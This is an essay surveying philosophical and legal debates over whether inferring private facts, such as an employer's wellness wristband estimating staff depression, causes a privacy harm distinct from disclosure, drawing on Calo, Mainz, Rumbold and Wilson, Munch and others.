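# Privacy harms from inference and from disclosure

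## Disclosure, inference and privacy harm

Informational privacy concerns who has, controls or may obtain information about a person. A person can lose it through disclosure, when someone who lacked a piece of information gets it from that person, a third party or a leaked record. They can also lose it through inference, when someone works the information out from other things they know. People have always drawn conclusions about their neighbours and colleagues, but software now does this for very large numbers of people, often from records that look trivial on their own. Hernández (2025), in *The Epistemology of Privacy*, points to research on inferring depression from social media activity, and to supermarket purchases as a clue to pregnancy.

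Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether inference harms people in a way that disclosure does not. One invented example helps to separate the issues.

### The wristband example

A company gives its 1,000 staff wristbands as part of a wellness scheme. The wristbands record pulse and skin conductance (how easily the skin carries a small electric current, which changes with sweating) and send the readings to the scheme's vendor. The vendor's software then estimates which staff are depressed. Nobody has disclosed a diagnosis, and some of the staff have none to disclose because they have never spoken to a doctor about their mood.

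Employers already buy similar devices. *COVID-19 Employee Health Checks Create New Privacy Risks* gives the example of Fitbit Care, which offers employers a customised storefront to encourage staff to use the device. According to *Steps, Sleep, Safety* (2026), HIPAA, the main US health privacy statute, leaves health data from wearables vulnerable because it applies to certain kinds of organisation and not to health data as such.

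Take one employee, Ruth. Four things happen between her wrist and any effect on her life.

1. Collection. The wristband records Ruth's pulse and skin conductance, and the vendor receives the readings. This is a disclosure, and Ruth more or less agreed to it when she put the wristband on.
2. Pattern. The vendor finds out how such readings go together with depression by studying other people, say a few thousand volunteers who wore the same device and answered a clinical questionnaire. The volunteers disclosed something about themselves. Ruth did not.
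3. Conclusion. The software applies the pattern to Ruth's readings and produces an estimate: probably depressed. Nobody passes on an existing piece of information at this point, because the estimate did not exist until the software produced it.
4. Action. Someone uses the estimate. The company might offer Ruth counselling, or her manager might leave her off a promotion list. If the vendor sends the company a list of names, it discloses inferred information. If the software simply changes Ruth's shifts, and no person ever sees the estimate, there may be no disclosure here either.

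The sensitive fact therefore first appears at a step where nobody discloses anything. Ruth could read the whole consent form, agree to share her pulse, and still not know that the vendor could use it to estimate her mood. She also could not have prevented the vendor from learning the pattern. *Privacy Dependencies* (Barocas and Levy, 2019) describes how one person's privacy depends on what other people do and disclose, and traces these dependencies to social ties, similarities and differences. The wristband relies on similarity, because Ruth's readings look like those of volunteers she has never met.

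Not everyone separates inference from disclosure in this way. Statisticians speak of "inferential disclosure", which, as *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) explains, occurs when an intruder combines a statistical agency's published data with other information to learn something about a person, possibly without certainty. The term is convenient for an agency deciding what to publish, but it is less helpful here because it presupposes that inference is a form of disclosure, which is the point in dispute.

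### Certain and probable inference

Some inferences are certain. Suppose the company announces that all four people at its smallest depot have joined the scheme. Anyone who believes this and knows that Tom works there can be sure that he has joined.

The estimate about Ruth is only probable. Suppose that her readings resemble those of a group of volunteers, six in ten of whom were depressed. Ruth may well be one of the other four. (These figures are invented, and real error rates are a separate matter.)

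When an inference is only probable, it is hard to say where privacy loss begins. If the vendor knows only that one in ten of the workforce is depressed, it can say that Ruth has a one in ten chance of being depressed. Few people would call this a loss of Ruth's privacy, since the same is true of every employee. If her own readings move the figure to six in ten, the vendor has learned something about her in particular, but it is much harder to say how big the move must be to count as a privacy loss. In a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, European data protection regulators defined inference as deducing an attribute "with significant probability" but did not make that phrase precise. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) identifies the same gap, and treats the line between a true privacy loss and a legitimate statistical inference as a central problem in measuring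 anonymity. The legal scholars Cofone and Robertson avoid a sharp line by treating privacy as a spectrum. On their model, Ruth's privacy loss is a matter of degree, and a yes or no answer would be misleading.

### Loss and violation

Much of the argument about inference turns on three words that people often use interchangeably: loss, violation and harm.

A privacy loss is a fact about what others know or can access. In Hernández's definition, one person loses privacy to another over a piece of personal information when the other person accesses it. In her example, someone in a café willingly tells a friend something personal, and no one overhears. The speaker has lost some privacy to the friend, but nothing bad has happened. If a stranger eavesdrops, the speaker also loses privacy to the stranger. The eavesdropping is a violation, a wrong that infringes the speaker's right to privacy.

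In *Untangling Privacy* (2020), Skopek uses outcome-based criteria for a loss of privacy and path-based criteria for a violation. A loss depends on what the observer ends up knowing, and a violation depends on how the observer came to know it. Suppose Ruth is in fact depressed, and her manager knows because she told him, because he opened a letter from her doctor, or because the wristband software flagged her. The outcome is the same in all three cases, so the loss is too, but the paths are very different. Ruth chose to tell him, and opening the letter was plainly wrong. The dispute about inference is over whether the software's path is more like opening the letter or like something more innocent, such as noticing that a colleague looks tired.

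Skopek thinks that many writers confuse losses of privacy with violations of privacy rights. One of his examples is an employer who rejects a job applicant because of a health trait inferred from non-health data in the application. Many scholars see a violation of privacy rights in such cases, but Skopek argues that they are often mistaken. Even someone who disagrees with him about the applicant can accept that the employer's knowledge of something private does not by itself show that the employer violated a privacy right in finding it out.

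### Subjective and objective harm

A privacy harm, in the usual sense, is a setback to a person's interests caused by a loss or violation of privacy. In an influential paper, *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2010), the legal scholar Ryan Calo sorts nearly all such harms into two categories. Subjective harm is the perception of unwanted observation, felt as anxiety, embarrassment or fear by someone who believes that others are watching. Objective harm is the unanticipated or coerced use of information about a person against that person. Calo compares the two to assault and battery in tort law, where assault is the apprehension of an unwanted touch and battery is the touch itself.

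Both of Calo's categories apply to the wristband. If Ruth hears what the software does and starts worrying about what her pulse reveals, she suffers subjective harm. If her manager drops her from the promotion list because of the estimate, she suffers objective harm. Neither definition requires a disclosure, and Calo writes that observation "can also include inference", as when people observe something about someone based on what they already know.

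They also do not require a human observer. The judge and scholar Richard Posner held that no privacy harm occurs until the information reaches a "sentient being", so a computer handling it is not enough. Calo answers with a hypothetical in which the police ask a psychologist for her session notes and promise that no officer will read them. Instead, a program will scan the notes and send a ticket to every patient who mentions smoking marijuana. It would be odd to say that the patients' privacy was never at stake. The same reasoning applies to software that changes Ruth's shifts without anyone reading her estimate.

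Calo also holds that using information to justify an action can be a privacy harm only if the information relates specifically to the person, which a general pattern does not. Suppose the vendor's research showed that night work is associated with depression, and the company shortened night shifts for everyone. Ruth would have no privacy complaint, even if she liked the long shifts. She would have one if the company acted on a conclusion about her.

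Calo suggests ranking subjective harms by multiplying how much a person dislikes a given kind of observation by how extensive the observation is. Each passer-by might mind a security camera only a little, say two out of ten, but a city-wide camera network could still do serious harm. Inference complicates this calculation because Ruth may hardly mind a company knowing her pulse but mind a great deal if it infers her mood. An employer that asks staff only how they feel about sharing their pulse will get reassuring answers that don't reflect how they feel about it inferring their mood.

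### How loss, violation and harm come apart

Each of the three can occur without the other two, as some variations on the example show.

| Case | Loss | Violation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth tells a trusted colleague that she is depressed, and he is kind about it | Yes | No | No |
| A manager tries to break into the vendor's database to read Ruth's estimate, and fails | No | Yes, if attempts count | No |
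| The manager gets in and reads a correct estimate, but does nothing with it, and Ruth never finds out | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Ruth wrongly believes that her manager watches her pulse all day, and becomes anxious | No | No | Yes, for Calo |

In the case of the failed break-in, Hernández relies on the philosopher Carissa Véliz's view that the right to privacy is robust, meaning that it forbids attempts and intentions to invade someone's privacy as well as successful invasions. A critic could say that the manager did wrong but that Ruth lost no privacy.

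The anxious employee is Calo's most surprising case. He accepts that a person with a delusion of surveillance suffers a privacy harm although no one has done anything, just as a branch that falls on someone in high winds does harm although nobody committed a violation. On the usual definition, Ruth's anxiety would not qualify, because it does not come from any actual loss or violation. Calo cites evidence that the effect is real. In one experiment, customers buying embarrassing products felt measurably more uncomfortable when a dummy camera pointed at the till. A wristband with no sensor in it might have a similar effect on office workers.

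The case of the undetected manager matters most for inference. Calo says that Ruth has suffered no privacy harm unless and until she finds out or someone uses the information against her. He imagines an inventor with a telescope strong enough to watch living beings on a distant planet whom she can never affect. The inventor doesn't trouble him, and he suspects that a hidden Peeping Tom makes us uneasy because we know about him and the victim does not. The comparison doesn't quite fit an office, because the inventor can never be caught or act on what she sees, whereas Ruth's manager can act on the estimate next month. Calo would reply that this is only a risk of harm.

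Other scholars place the harm earlier. *Recognizing Privacy Harm* takes up Ignacio Cofone's distinction between privacy loss, privacy harm and consequential damages, under which harm can arise at the level of information long before any concrete injury. Citron and Solove (2022) argue that many privacy violations go without remedy because the law fails to recognise the harm. In the wristband scheme, if the vendor stores 1,000 estimates that nobody acts on and the staff never hear about, it has harmed no one yet on Calo's account but may already have done so on Cofone's.

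### Control and access

These disagreements stem from two accounts of what privacy is. On the control account, a person has privacy when they have some kind of control over their personal information. On the access account, a person has privacy to the extent that others do not actually access that information.

The access and control accounts disagree about cases that Menges describes in *Three Control Views on Privacy*. In one imagined case, a neighbour points an X-ray device at a couple's home while they are fighting, but refuses to use it. The couple seem to have lost some control, though nobody has seen anything. In the opposite case, a man tells strangers about his drinking, which gives them access while he remains in control throughout. The vendor is in the neighbour's position while it holds Ruth's readings but has not run the depression software. An access theorist would say that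 her mood is still private. A control theorist may be less sure, although Menges argues that some versions of the control account can handle the X-ray case. His own version asks whether the person is the right kind of source of the flow of information. Ruth is the source of her pulse readings, but it is doubtful that she is the right kind of source of an estimate she never foresaw.

Hernández, again following Véliz, defines the loss of privacy in terms of access and the right to privacy in terms of something close to control. Law has a similar split. Bambauer contrasts a property approach to privacy, which treats losing control of one's data as a harm in itself, with a torts approach that manages risks. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which evaluates information flows by the norms of their setting, belongs to neither camp.

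Daniel Solove has long doubted that any single definition of privacy will do. He lists sixteen kinds of activity that cause privacy problems. *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, Open Rights Group's summary of the list, places disclosure under the spreading of information and "aggregation" under its processing. Aggregation means gathering pieces of data about a person, which together can reveal facts she did not expect anyone to know. The wristband case is similar, but the vendor's conclusion also rests on data about strangers. *SkillPrivus* (2026), which presents a method for finding privacy violations in add-on "skills" for AI agents, adds a separate category for inference to Solove's sixteen. In one of its examples, a skill with permission to search a user's browsing history also works out what type of device the user has. The method reports a violation even though no data leaves the machine.

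Solove's list has not settled the argument about definitions. Angel and Calo (2024) criticised his approach, and Solove (2026) defended it in *Against Privacy Essentialism*. Ruth's case therefore has to be assessed without an agreed definition. When the software marks her as probably depressed, does she suffer the same harm that a leaked diagnosis would have caused, a different harm, or no privacy harm at all?

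## The view that inference adds no new kind of harm

There are two arguments that the software does Ruth no new kind of harm. On the first, nobody violates a privacy right by drawing conclusions from information they hold legitimately, and the vendor holds Ruth's readings with her agreement. On the second, predicting a secret is the same wrong as prying it out, so the vendor wrongs Ruth just as it would by opening the letter from her doctor. Neither argument needs a special category for inference, and both concern moral rather than legal rights.

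### Waiving a right to privacy

The argument that the vendor does no wrong starts from a 1975 article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, treat her position as the canonical one before arguing against it. Thomson imagines that you own a picture and have a right that other people not look at it. You might invite someone to look, force someone to look, or simply not mind who looks. You might also absent-mindedly leave the picture where a visitor would have to go to some trouble to avoid seeing it, or where nobody could reasonably guess that it belonged to anyone. Thomson thinks you have waived your right in all five cases, although you did not mean to in the last two. Waiving a right releases other people from the corresponding duty, so nobody who then looks at the picture wrongs you.

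Thomson does not discuss inference, but Rumbold and Wilson think her reasoning extends to it. Suppose the picture shows you at high school. A viewer may be able to tell which school you went to, how happy you were and what sort of people you spent time with. If you have waived your right over the picture, you seem to have waived your right over these conclusions too.

Thomson also claims that someone can violate your right to privacy by looking at you or listening to you, but never by "simply knowing something" about you. In one of her examples, she and her husband shout at each other with the windows open. She thinks a passer-by who stops to listen behaves badly but violates no right of theirs.

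### The Inference Principle

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, turns these ideas into a rule for data analysis that he calls the Inference Principle. Under this principle, anyone who obtains information legitimately may make any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. "Legitimately" is a moral term here and doesn't refer to the quality of the evidence.

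In Mainz's first example, which involves no computer, Smith tells Tom over the phone that he is on dialysis in his living room, and sends pictures of himself connected to the machine. Tom is a doctor and knows from a medical textbook that people on dialysis have dysfunctional kidneys. Smith doesn't know this, and he would not want Tom to know about his kidneys. Tom infers that Smith's kidneys are dysfunctional. Smith chose to tell him about the dialysis, anyone may read the textbook, and the rest is a simple deduction. Mainz finds it hard to see at which step Tom could have wronged Smith.

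The second example is closer to the wristband. Jones tells his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public databases and discovers that owners of that type of truck are very likely to vote Republican. Jones does vote Republican, but he keeps it to himself and doesn't know that his truck is evidence of it. When Tim runs the model on Jones, it returns a high probability that he votes Republican. The truck corresponds to Ruth's pulse, and the people in the databases correspond to the volunteers. Mainz again sees no violation, because Jones chose to tell Tim about the truck and Tim obtained the correlation honestly.

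Both examples rest on the idea that unobjectionable steps from an unobjectionable starting point can only lead to an unobjectionable result. Mainz compares this idea to Robert Nozick's theory of distributive justice, on which a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just one through just steps, however unequal it has become. On Nozick's theory, whether a fortune is just depends on its history, not its size. Likewise, on this view, an inference can't be judged legitimate or illegitimate by asking the person concerned whether she minds.

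Nozick's theory is controversial, so Mainz has to show that the objections to it don't defeat his own argument. One familiar objection is that real fortunes often have unjust origins. Mainz accepts the parallel point that companies and governments may have obtained much of their data illegitimately, in which case the principle does not justify their inferences. It doesn't imply that those inferences are wrong either, and he leaves open whether an inference from stolen data adds a second violation to the theft. Another objection is that extreme inequality seems unjust however it arose. Mainz thinks information differs from wealth in this respect. Few people think it unjust merely that one neighbour knows a great deal about Jones and another knows nothing, and one neighbour's knowledge doesn't reduce what the other can learn.

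He adds an argument from the privacy of thought. If Tom violates Smith's right by working out a fact in his own head, then a thought can violate a right, which many theorists find very hard to accept. A person with racist thoughts violates nobody's rights merely by having them, though acting on them may violate someone's rights. Readers who disagree can still accept the principle for computers, because in the truck case Tim infers nothing himself and only forms a belief by reading the output.

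Mainz accepts that inference can reduce someone's privacy in a purely descriptive sense, so that Jones suffers a privacy loss without a privacy violation. He also accepts that someone may wrongly use the conclusion afterwards, for example to manipulate voters with targeted advertising.

The principle has one exception, which Mainz mentions only in a footnote but which deserves more attention. Suppose Tom asks Smith about the dialysis because he knows what the answer will reveal, and knows that Smith doesn't realize this and would rather keep it from him. Mainz suggests we might then say that Tom got the information by deception, in which case the principle does not apply. This exception could exclude much of commercial profiling from the principle's protection. If the vendor collected Ruth's pulse to count calories and only later discovered the link with depression, it resembles the honest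 Tom, but if it designed the wristband to detect depression and told the staff that the scheme was about fitness, it resembles the dishonest one. Mainz also takes no position on what counts as obtaining information legitimately, so someone with strict views about consent could accept the principle and still condemn most of the profiling that companies do.

Skopek defends a related position in law. He thinks people often mistake five uses of data for violations of privacy rights. One is the case of the rejected job applicant. In the others, a landlord screens out applicants by a proxy for religion; police piece together someone's public movements and so discover their sexual and political orientation; an internet platform infers private facts from browsing history to tailor what it shows; and a government agency decides on an entitlement using an algorithm it cannot explain. Skopek judges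 violations by how someone obtained the information, so he denies that people have a right against the aggregation of their data or against every use they did not agree to, and he sees problems in restricting inferences.

Some of his cases support this better than others. The landlord's applicants can complain of religious discrimination, but they could do the same if the landlord had asked them about their religion. The applicant for the entitlement could object to an unexplained decision even if every fact behind it came from her own form. The police case is harder to explain this way. Even if the police never used the information, many people would still object to officers learning whom a person sleeps with by tracking every street he walked down.

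### Samaritans Radar

In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the United Kingdom and the Republic of Ireland, acted on reasoning much like Thomson's when it launched a web app called Radar. When a Twitter user signed up, Radar monitored the public tweets of everyone that user followed. It alerted the user if it detected a tweet, or a pattern of tweets, suggesting that someone "could be going through a tough time". Radar did not inform the people whose tweets it monitored, and Samaritans did not ask for their consent.

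In the FAQ it prepared for the launch, Samaritans said that all the data was public, "so user privacy is not an issue", and that the app did not look at private tweets. Within a couple of days, members of the public had started a petition on change.org. Rumbold and Wilson report that the petitioners thought Radar invaded people's privacy by gathering sensitive facts about their state of mind and passing them on. Samaritans was surprised by how many people were angry and how strongly they felt. It suspended Radar, and within nine days of the launch it had taken the app offline permanently.

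Public anger cannot establish whether Samaritans violated anyone's rights. The case also mixes inference with disclosure, because each alert sent one person a conclusion about another. But many Twitter users thought the charity's defence, that people who tweet in public have no privacy to lose, was plainly wrong, and Rumbold and Wilson tried to explain why those users might have been right.

### Facts that nobody meant to reveal

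Rumbold and Wilson accept that people can waive their right to privacy, and that they often do so by making something public. But in their view, a person can only waive a right intentionally. A driver who absent-mindedly leaves her keys in the car has been careless, but the car is still hers, and taking it is still theft.

Rumbold and Wilson think that Thomson confuses waiving a right with making a duty impossible to keep. If you leave your picture where a visitor cannot help seeing it, the visitor's duty not to look becomes "defunct", since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But he still has a duty not to describe the picture to other people, because he can keep that duty and your carelessness has not released him from it. Likewise, in the case of the quarrel by the open window, you may be unable to avoid hearing that your neighbours are having a row, but you can and should avoid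 straining to catch each word. They also think that someone who receives a salacious email by mistake should not read it, let alone send it on, because the sender never meant the recipient to have it, though commentators often find the recipient's obligations unclear.

Thomson's account overlooks cases in which a person intentionally publishes one thing without knowing that others can infer something else from it. Rumbold and Wilson describe an actress, Annabel, who keeps her rare genetic disorder secret. She agrees to donate her DNA to medical research and, to reassure the public, posts it online under her own name, not realising that anyone with the right training can deduce the disorder from it. Brian, a researcher, does so and tells the newspapers. On Thomson's view, Annabel has waived her right over the DNA and over whatever can be inferred from it. Rumbold and Wilson reply that she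 intended to publish only her DNA, so she kept her right over information about her illness, and Brian violated that right.

They borrow a reason for this from the philosopher Andrei Marmor, who grounds the right to privacy in people's interest in having a reasonable measure of control over how they present themselves to others. Annabel wanted to present herself to the public as healthy, and Brian took that choice away from her, just as he would have if he had stolen her medical file.

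The hardest case for Rumbold and Wilson is one in which Annabel never posts her DNA, but tells Sherlock Holmes some stories at a party, and by thinking them over he deduces that she has the disorder. They accept that Holmes would have a duty not to spread the news and, with some surprise, that he infringes her right as soon as he makes any effort to work it out. Smaller versions of this are common in ordinary life. You notice a colleague's new clothes and manner and conclude that she is in a new relationship, or you work out over a family meal that your sister has lost her job.

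They "bite the bullet", in their own phrase, for people who know that a fact is private and that its owner revealed it unintentionally. But they soften the view in three ways. First, many inferences are involuntary, and the duty lapses where nobody could help drawing the conclusion. Their example is a friend who claims to have spent the summer training as a cordon bleu chef and then serves you a coq au vin that shows he did not. Second, opinions about someone's character are exempt, because whether a person is wise or modest is a judgment others make about her, not something she holds in private. Third, they distinguish infringing a right, which other considerations can justify, from violating it, which is wrong overall. Telling the family that your sister has lost her job may infringe her right and still be acceptable, if the family can then support her.

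This last distinction offered Samaritans a better defence than its claim that privacy was not an issue. The charity could have admitted that Radar infringed people's privacy and argued that the chance of preventing a suicide justified the infringement. It would then have had to show that the alerts did some good and that asking for consent was impractical.

Rumbold and Wilson propose that data analysts should not appropriate or disclose information that they have reason to think a person wished to keep private. Under this rule, Brian could publish the colour of Annabel's eyes, which he could also read from her DNA, because he has no reason to think that she minds. Rumbold and Wilson advise a research project that tries to detect seasonal flu from people's tweets. They judge it acceptable because flu carries no stigma and people who tweet about cold-like symptoms are evidently relaxed about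 others knowing. Radar fails the test because most people treat suicidal thoughts as private.

The rule depends heavily on what an analyst can reasonably expect, and Rumbold and Wilson admit that this is a rough standard. Someone may leave a diary about suicidal thoughts lying around half by accident and half in the hope that a relative will read it. Expectations also vary with culture. A photograph of a married Orthodox Jewish woman with her hair down may be a serious matter to her, while the villager in rural England who shares it has no idea. Neither difficulty does much to excuse the wristband vendor, because no employer could seriously claim that it had no reason to think its staff would want to keep depression private.

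### X-raying a safe and predicting what is in it

Rumbold and Wilson rely on intuitions about when someone has waived a right. Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, thinks that they overlook a difficulty about evidence, and that a stronger argument could support a similar conclusion. The difficulty is that analysts' conclusions are usually statistical. For example, if most pit bulls are dangerous and this dog is a pit bull, then it is probably dangerous. Such reasoning can justify a credence, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, but it is less clear that it can ever justify outright belief, as seeing the dog bite someone would. An X-ray of a private safe seems to show what is inside, while a prediction gives only a probability. If violating privacy means finding something out, perhaps a prediction never violates it.

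Munch defends what he calls the symmetry thesis, that there is not necessarily any morally relevant difference between using an X-ray device to see what is in someone's safe and using predictive technology to infer it, at least where the two kinds of evidence are about equally strong. This condition matters because X-rays are fallible too. The owner might have installed a jamming device that produces a false image. Suppose each method gives the right answer 85 times in 100. The owner has the same secret and the snooper has equally strong grounds for confidence about it, so the only difference is how the snooper got the evidence.

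The obvious reply is that people treat statistical evidence differently from other evidence, and that courts have reason to. Philosophers call this the proof paradox. Suppose a woman's work patterns suggest an 80% chance that she was in a building when a crime took place. Many people think a court should not convict her on that figure alone, though they would let it rely on an eyewitness who is no more reliable. There is no agreed explanation. *Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* argues that the refusal to convict reflects the defendant's right to security. On this account, trials risk harming people, so the state must be disposed to guard against wrongful harm, and it cannot ignore the possibility of innocence that statistics leave open.

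If statistics are too weak to convict someone, they might also be too weak to violate anyone's privacy. But relying on statistics makes a verdict objectionable, whereas it makes snooping look harmless. Munch accepts that statistical evidence may be inferior in some way, and asks whether that matters to the reasons people have for wanting privacy. He goes through the leading accounts of why privacy violations are wrong and checks whether each reason still holds when the snooper ends up with only a probability.

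People fear that others will use what they learn against them, and a probable inference can be enough to justify that fear. A bigot who wants to harass gay men does not need proof that a man is gay, and studies of discrimination show that people are often willing to act on poor proxies for group membership. A well-founded estimate of 85% is enough to put the victim at risk. Inference can also weaken control over self-presentation. Ruth cannot easily present herself as cheerful to a manager who has a report describing her as "probably depressed". Munch concludes that the most influential accounts of privacy can all explain what might be wrong with some statistical inferences, either directly or with a few plausible additions. He calls the interest at stake "credal privacy", meaning privacy against other people's degrees of confidence, as opposed to their full beliefs.

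One remaining objection is that being seen by someone may be especially degrading. He tests this with two cases. In one, a hidden camera films a man in his bathroom, and steam from the shower slightly blurs the picture. In the other, someone feeds mundane facts about the man into an algorithm that predicts exactly what he is doing there. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, about 0.85. Most people will find the camera worse, and he is willing to grant that it is.

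He denies, however, that the difference has anything to do with statistics. Printing a photograph of a celebrity on the toilet is worse than printing a careful written description of the same photograph, although both rest on the same evidence. If the bathroom algorithm produced a realistic fake video instead of a written prediction, that would seem about as bad as the camera, although the evidence would be purely statistical. Exposure feels naked because of the form in which the information appears, and information from either kind of evidence can appear as a picture or in words. The wristband software would escape the charge of naked exposure because it produces a score, but a version that generated a video of Ruth crying at home would be open to it.

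Munch acknowledges the limits of this kind of argument. It shows only that two cases match on every relevant feature anyone has considered, and a critic may always find another on which they differ. It can also be used in reverse, so a reader who is sure that prediction is harmless could decide to worry less about X-rays. Munch does not say which inferences violate privacy, since that depends on which account of the wrong is correct. He claims only that whatever makes it wrong to X-ray the safe can also make it wrong to predict what is inside.

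### What neighbours and companies can avoid

Mainz replies to both opponents. Against Rumbold and Wilson, he denies that waiving a right must be intentional. Some philosophers hold that consent is an act of communication, and people can communicate things they don't intend. On such a view, Smith might waive his right over his medical information by behaving in a way that communicates consent, even if he never meant to give it. Mainz takes this point from Munch, who thinks Rumbold and Wilson's conclusion is broadly right but their argument for it is too quick.

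The reply works better for some cases than others. Mainz notes that many people now know that companies draw inferences from what they share online, so posting might well communicate that they accept this. It is harder to see how Jones communicates consent to anything about his vote by talking about his truck.

His most effective reply is that their view demands too much of ordinary people. Suppose that Tim learned the link between trucks and voting long before Jones moved in next door, and knows he won't be able to help inferring how Jones votes. On their view, Tim seems to have at least some obligation to look away when Jones drives up, and to cover his ears when Jones starts talking about the truck, even though Jones wants to talk about it. If Tim lacked only the reasoning skills to make the inference, he would have some obligation not to take an introductory logic course.

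Rumbold and Wilson do allow that a duty may lapse when keeping it would be unreasonably burdensome. Mainz answers that duties do not usually lapse as soon as they become inconvenient. People who think it too demanding to keep rescuing distant strangers forever still think they should rescue some. If Jones's interest in hiding his politics matters as much as Rumbold and Wilson suppose, Tim should put his fingers in his ears at least a few times.

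This is a serious problem for a duty that applies to neighbours and dinner guests, because people cannot always choose what to think. The vendor, however, chooses to infer Ruth's depression. Somebody has to recruit volunteers, fit a model and run it on her readings, and the company could decline to do any of these. For software, Mainz relies instead on the judgement that Tim does nothing wrong when he reads his computer's output, which Rumbold and Wilson deny.

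He offers only a brief note against the symmetry thesis and says that a full answer is beyond his paper. He suggests that the Inference Principle explains why X-rays seem objectionable and statistical inferences do not. The person with the X-ray device has no legitimate access to the safe, while the person with the algorithm started from information that was legitimately theirs. This explains the intuition well, but Munch can accept it and still ask why the difference should matter so much to the owner, who is equally exposed either way. The main question is whether the right to privacy forbids certain ways of finding things out, as Thomson, Skopek and Mainz believe, or protects certain interests against anyone who would set them back. If it protects interests, starting from legitimately held information only partly excuses the inference.

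Munch extends the thought about interests to belief, arguing that privacy rights may sometimes affect what people ought to believe and may even give them a duty to suspend judgement about someone else's private affairs. This contradicts Thomson's remark about simply knowing something. Munch points out that his argument needs controversial premises, including that people have enough direct control over their beliefs, and that a follower of Thomson could take the conclusion as a reason to reject the premises.

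### When one person's sharing exposes another

Unlike Smith and Jones, many people who are the subject of an inference supplied no facts about themselves. Mainz considers someone who has no Facebook profile and hides her political views. Facebook infers them from what her friends post and from the fact that friends often agree about politics. Researchers have described such "shadow profiles" of people who never joined. Mainz doesn't think the inference violates her rights, because people draw similar conclusions about their friends' friends all the time, and he thinks it makes no difference in principle that Facebook does this to many people or more accurately. He concedes that Facebook may have acted wrongly earlier, when it invited users to import their phone contacts and so collected the names and contact details of people who had not agreed.

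If the inference is wrong, the friends who posted might also be partly to blame. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, examine this through the example of identical twins, Peter and Carl. Peter sends a DNA sample to 23andMe, learns that he has a hereditary predisposition to a heart disease, and posts the news on social media. Carl phones him, furious. He took a similar test years ago and told nobody, because the result would have revealed Peter's predisposition as well as his own. Peter says he has a right to share facts about himself, and Carl says he has a right to keep facts about himself from others, but they can't both get what they want.

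Munch and Mainz do not decide between the brothers. They argue that the case does not generalise into a common duty not to share facts about oneself. They start from the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger's idea that a right is justified in a given form only if the people who must respect it can, in principle, find out what it requires of them. Otherwise people will wrong others through mistakes they had no real chance of avoiding, or give up harmless things for fear of making such mistakes. Suppose that Miles is worried about his brother and confides in a friend, carefully avoiding any mention of health. The friend happens to have been reading medical journals and works out a good deal about the brother's condition. Miles could not have known what his friend was able to infer, so it would be unfair to call him a wrongdoer.

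Munch and Mainz apply the same reasoning to people who share facts about themselves. If you send an acquaintance a photograph of yourself at the beach, he might infer an early stage of skin cancer from your skin tone and a serious quarrel with your partner from your missing wedding ring. Sending the picture might waive only your right over the picture itself, or also your right over whatever anyone could infer from it. On the second reading, you would bear consequences you could not foresee. This makes two choices, and they compare how fairly each combination distributes the burden of honest mistakes.

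| | Sharing waives the right over the shared fact only | Sharing also waives the right over what others can infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| People need not worry about what their sharing reveals about others | Acceptable | Unfair to those who share facts about themselves |
| People must avoid sharing what could reveal facts about others | Unfair to those who have the duty | Unfair to both |

Only the first combination remains. The twins are a special case because everyone knows that identical twins share their genes, so Peter could hardly claim that he did not foresee what his post would reveal. Most inferences are harder to foresee. The volunteers who answered the vendor's questionnaire could not have known what their answers would reveal about Ruth, so on this argument they did not wrong her.

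The result means that the Inference Principle needs a different foundation. In his earlier paper, Mainz wrote that someone who waives the right over a piece of information also waives it over anything inferred from that information. Munch and Mainz reject that reading of a waiver in their joint paper, as Rumbold and Wilson had when they criticized Thomson. The principle can survive if people never had a right against inference to waive, but Munch and Mainz leave open whether such a right exists.

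Munch and Mainz also allow that those who make the inferences may have duties. Miles could not see into his friend's mind, but a company that has built a predictive model knows what the model is for. Similarly, owners of anonymised databases can have a duty to reduce the risk of re-identification, because they have well-documented ways of learning how others might do it. Companies that routinely exploit people's similarities may have special duties to the people they target, and the public may have a shared duty to regulate those companies. An individual who knowingly gives data to such a company might do wrong by contributing to its plans, but Munch and Mainz would not call this a violation of privacy.

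### Consequences for assessing privacy harm

Suppose Ruth's employer is writing an assessment of the wellness scheme, and the vendor obtained her readings honestly. If Mainz is right, the employer should check how the vendor got the readings and the volunteers' answers, and should separately check that managers treat staff fairly. But the step where the software produces its estimate needs no entry under privacy, because the inference wronged nobody.

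That conclusion needs a premise that Mainz does not supply. His Inference Principle concerns violations of rights, but on Calo's view, Ruth's distress when she lies awake wondering what her pulse reveals is a privacy harm whether or not anyone has violated her rights. Someone could therefore accept the principle in full and still want the assessment to include her distress. To leave it out, the employer would have to add that only a rights violation can cause a privacy harm, or classify her distress as some other kind of harm.

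If Rumbold and Wilson or Munch are right, the employer's assessment needs no new heading for inference, but its entries under the existing heading are incomplete. They probably record 1,000 people sharing their pulse, which looks minor. They should also record up to 1,000 attempts to find out about someone's mental health without permission. It is difficult to say how far to discount these attempts because some of the estimates will be wrong, but the symmetry thesis provides a starting point. An employer that would rate secretly reading its staff's answers to a depression questionnaire as a severe intrusion should rate using the software similarly if the software's estimates are about as reliable, even if nobody ever leaks them.

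## The view that inference does a harm of its own

Several legal scholars and philosophers think the vendor's estimate is harmful in a different way from ordinary prying. In their view, lawmakers wrote most privacy rules for sensitive facts that already exist, in a file or in someone's memory, and the rules restrict who may collect or share them. A company that produces a new sensitive fact can obey all of these rules and still hurt people.

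These authors disagree about what the harm consists of, so they propose different remedies. They also point to several features that they think inference has and disclosure lacks. But some of these features are much older than computers, since people have long learned about one another through gossip, shrewd guesses and stolen papers.

### Nobody who could refuse

Crawford and Schultz (2013), in *Big Data and Due Process*, introduced the term "predictive privacy harm" for the risk of bias or discrimination that arises when a company inappropriately generates personal data about someone, as when the retailer Target predicted which of its customers were pregnant. Under the US rules they describe, a company would normally have to give customers notice and get their consent to ask about a pregnancy, but not to predict one, because the prediction collects nothing new.

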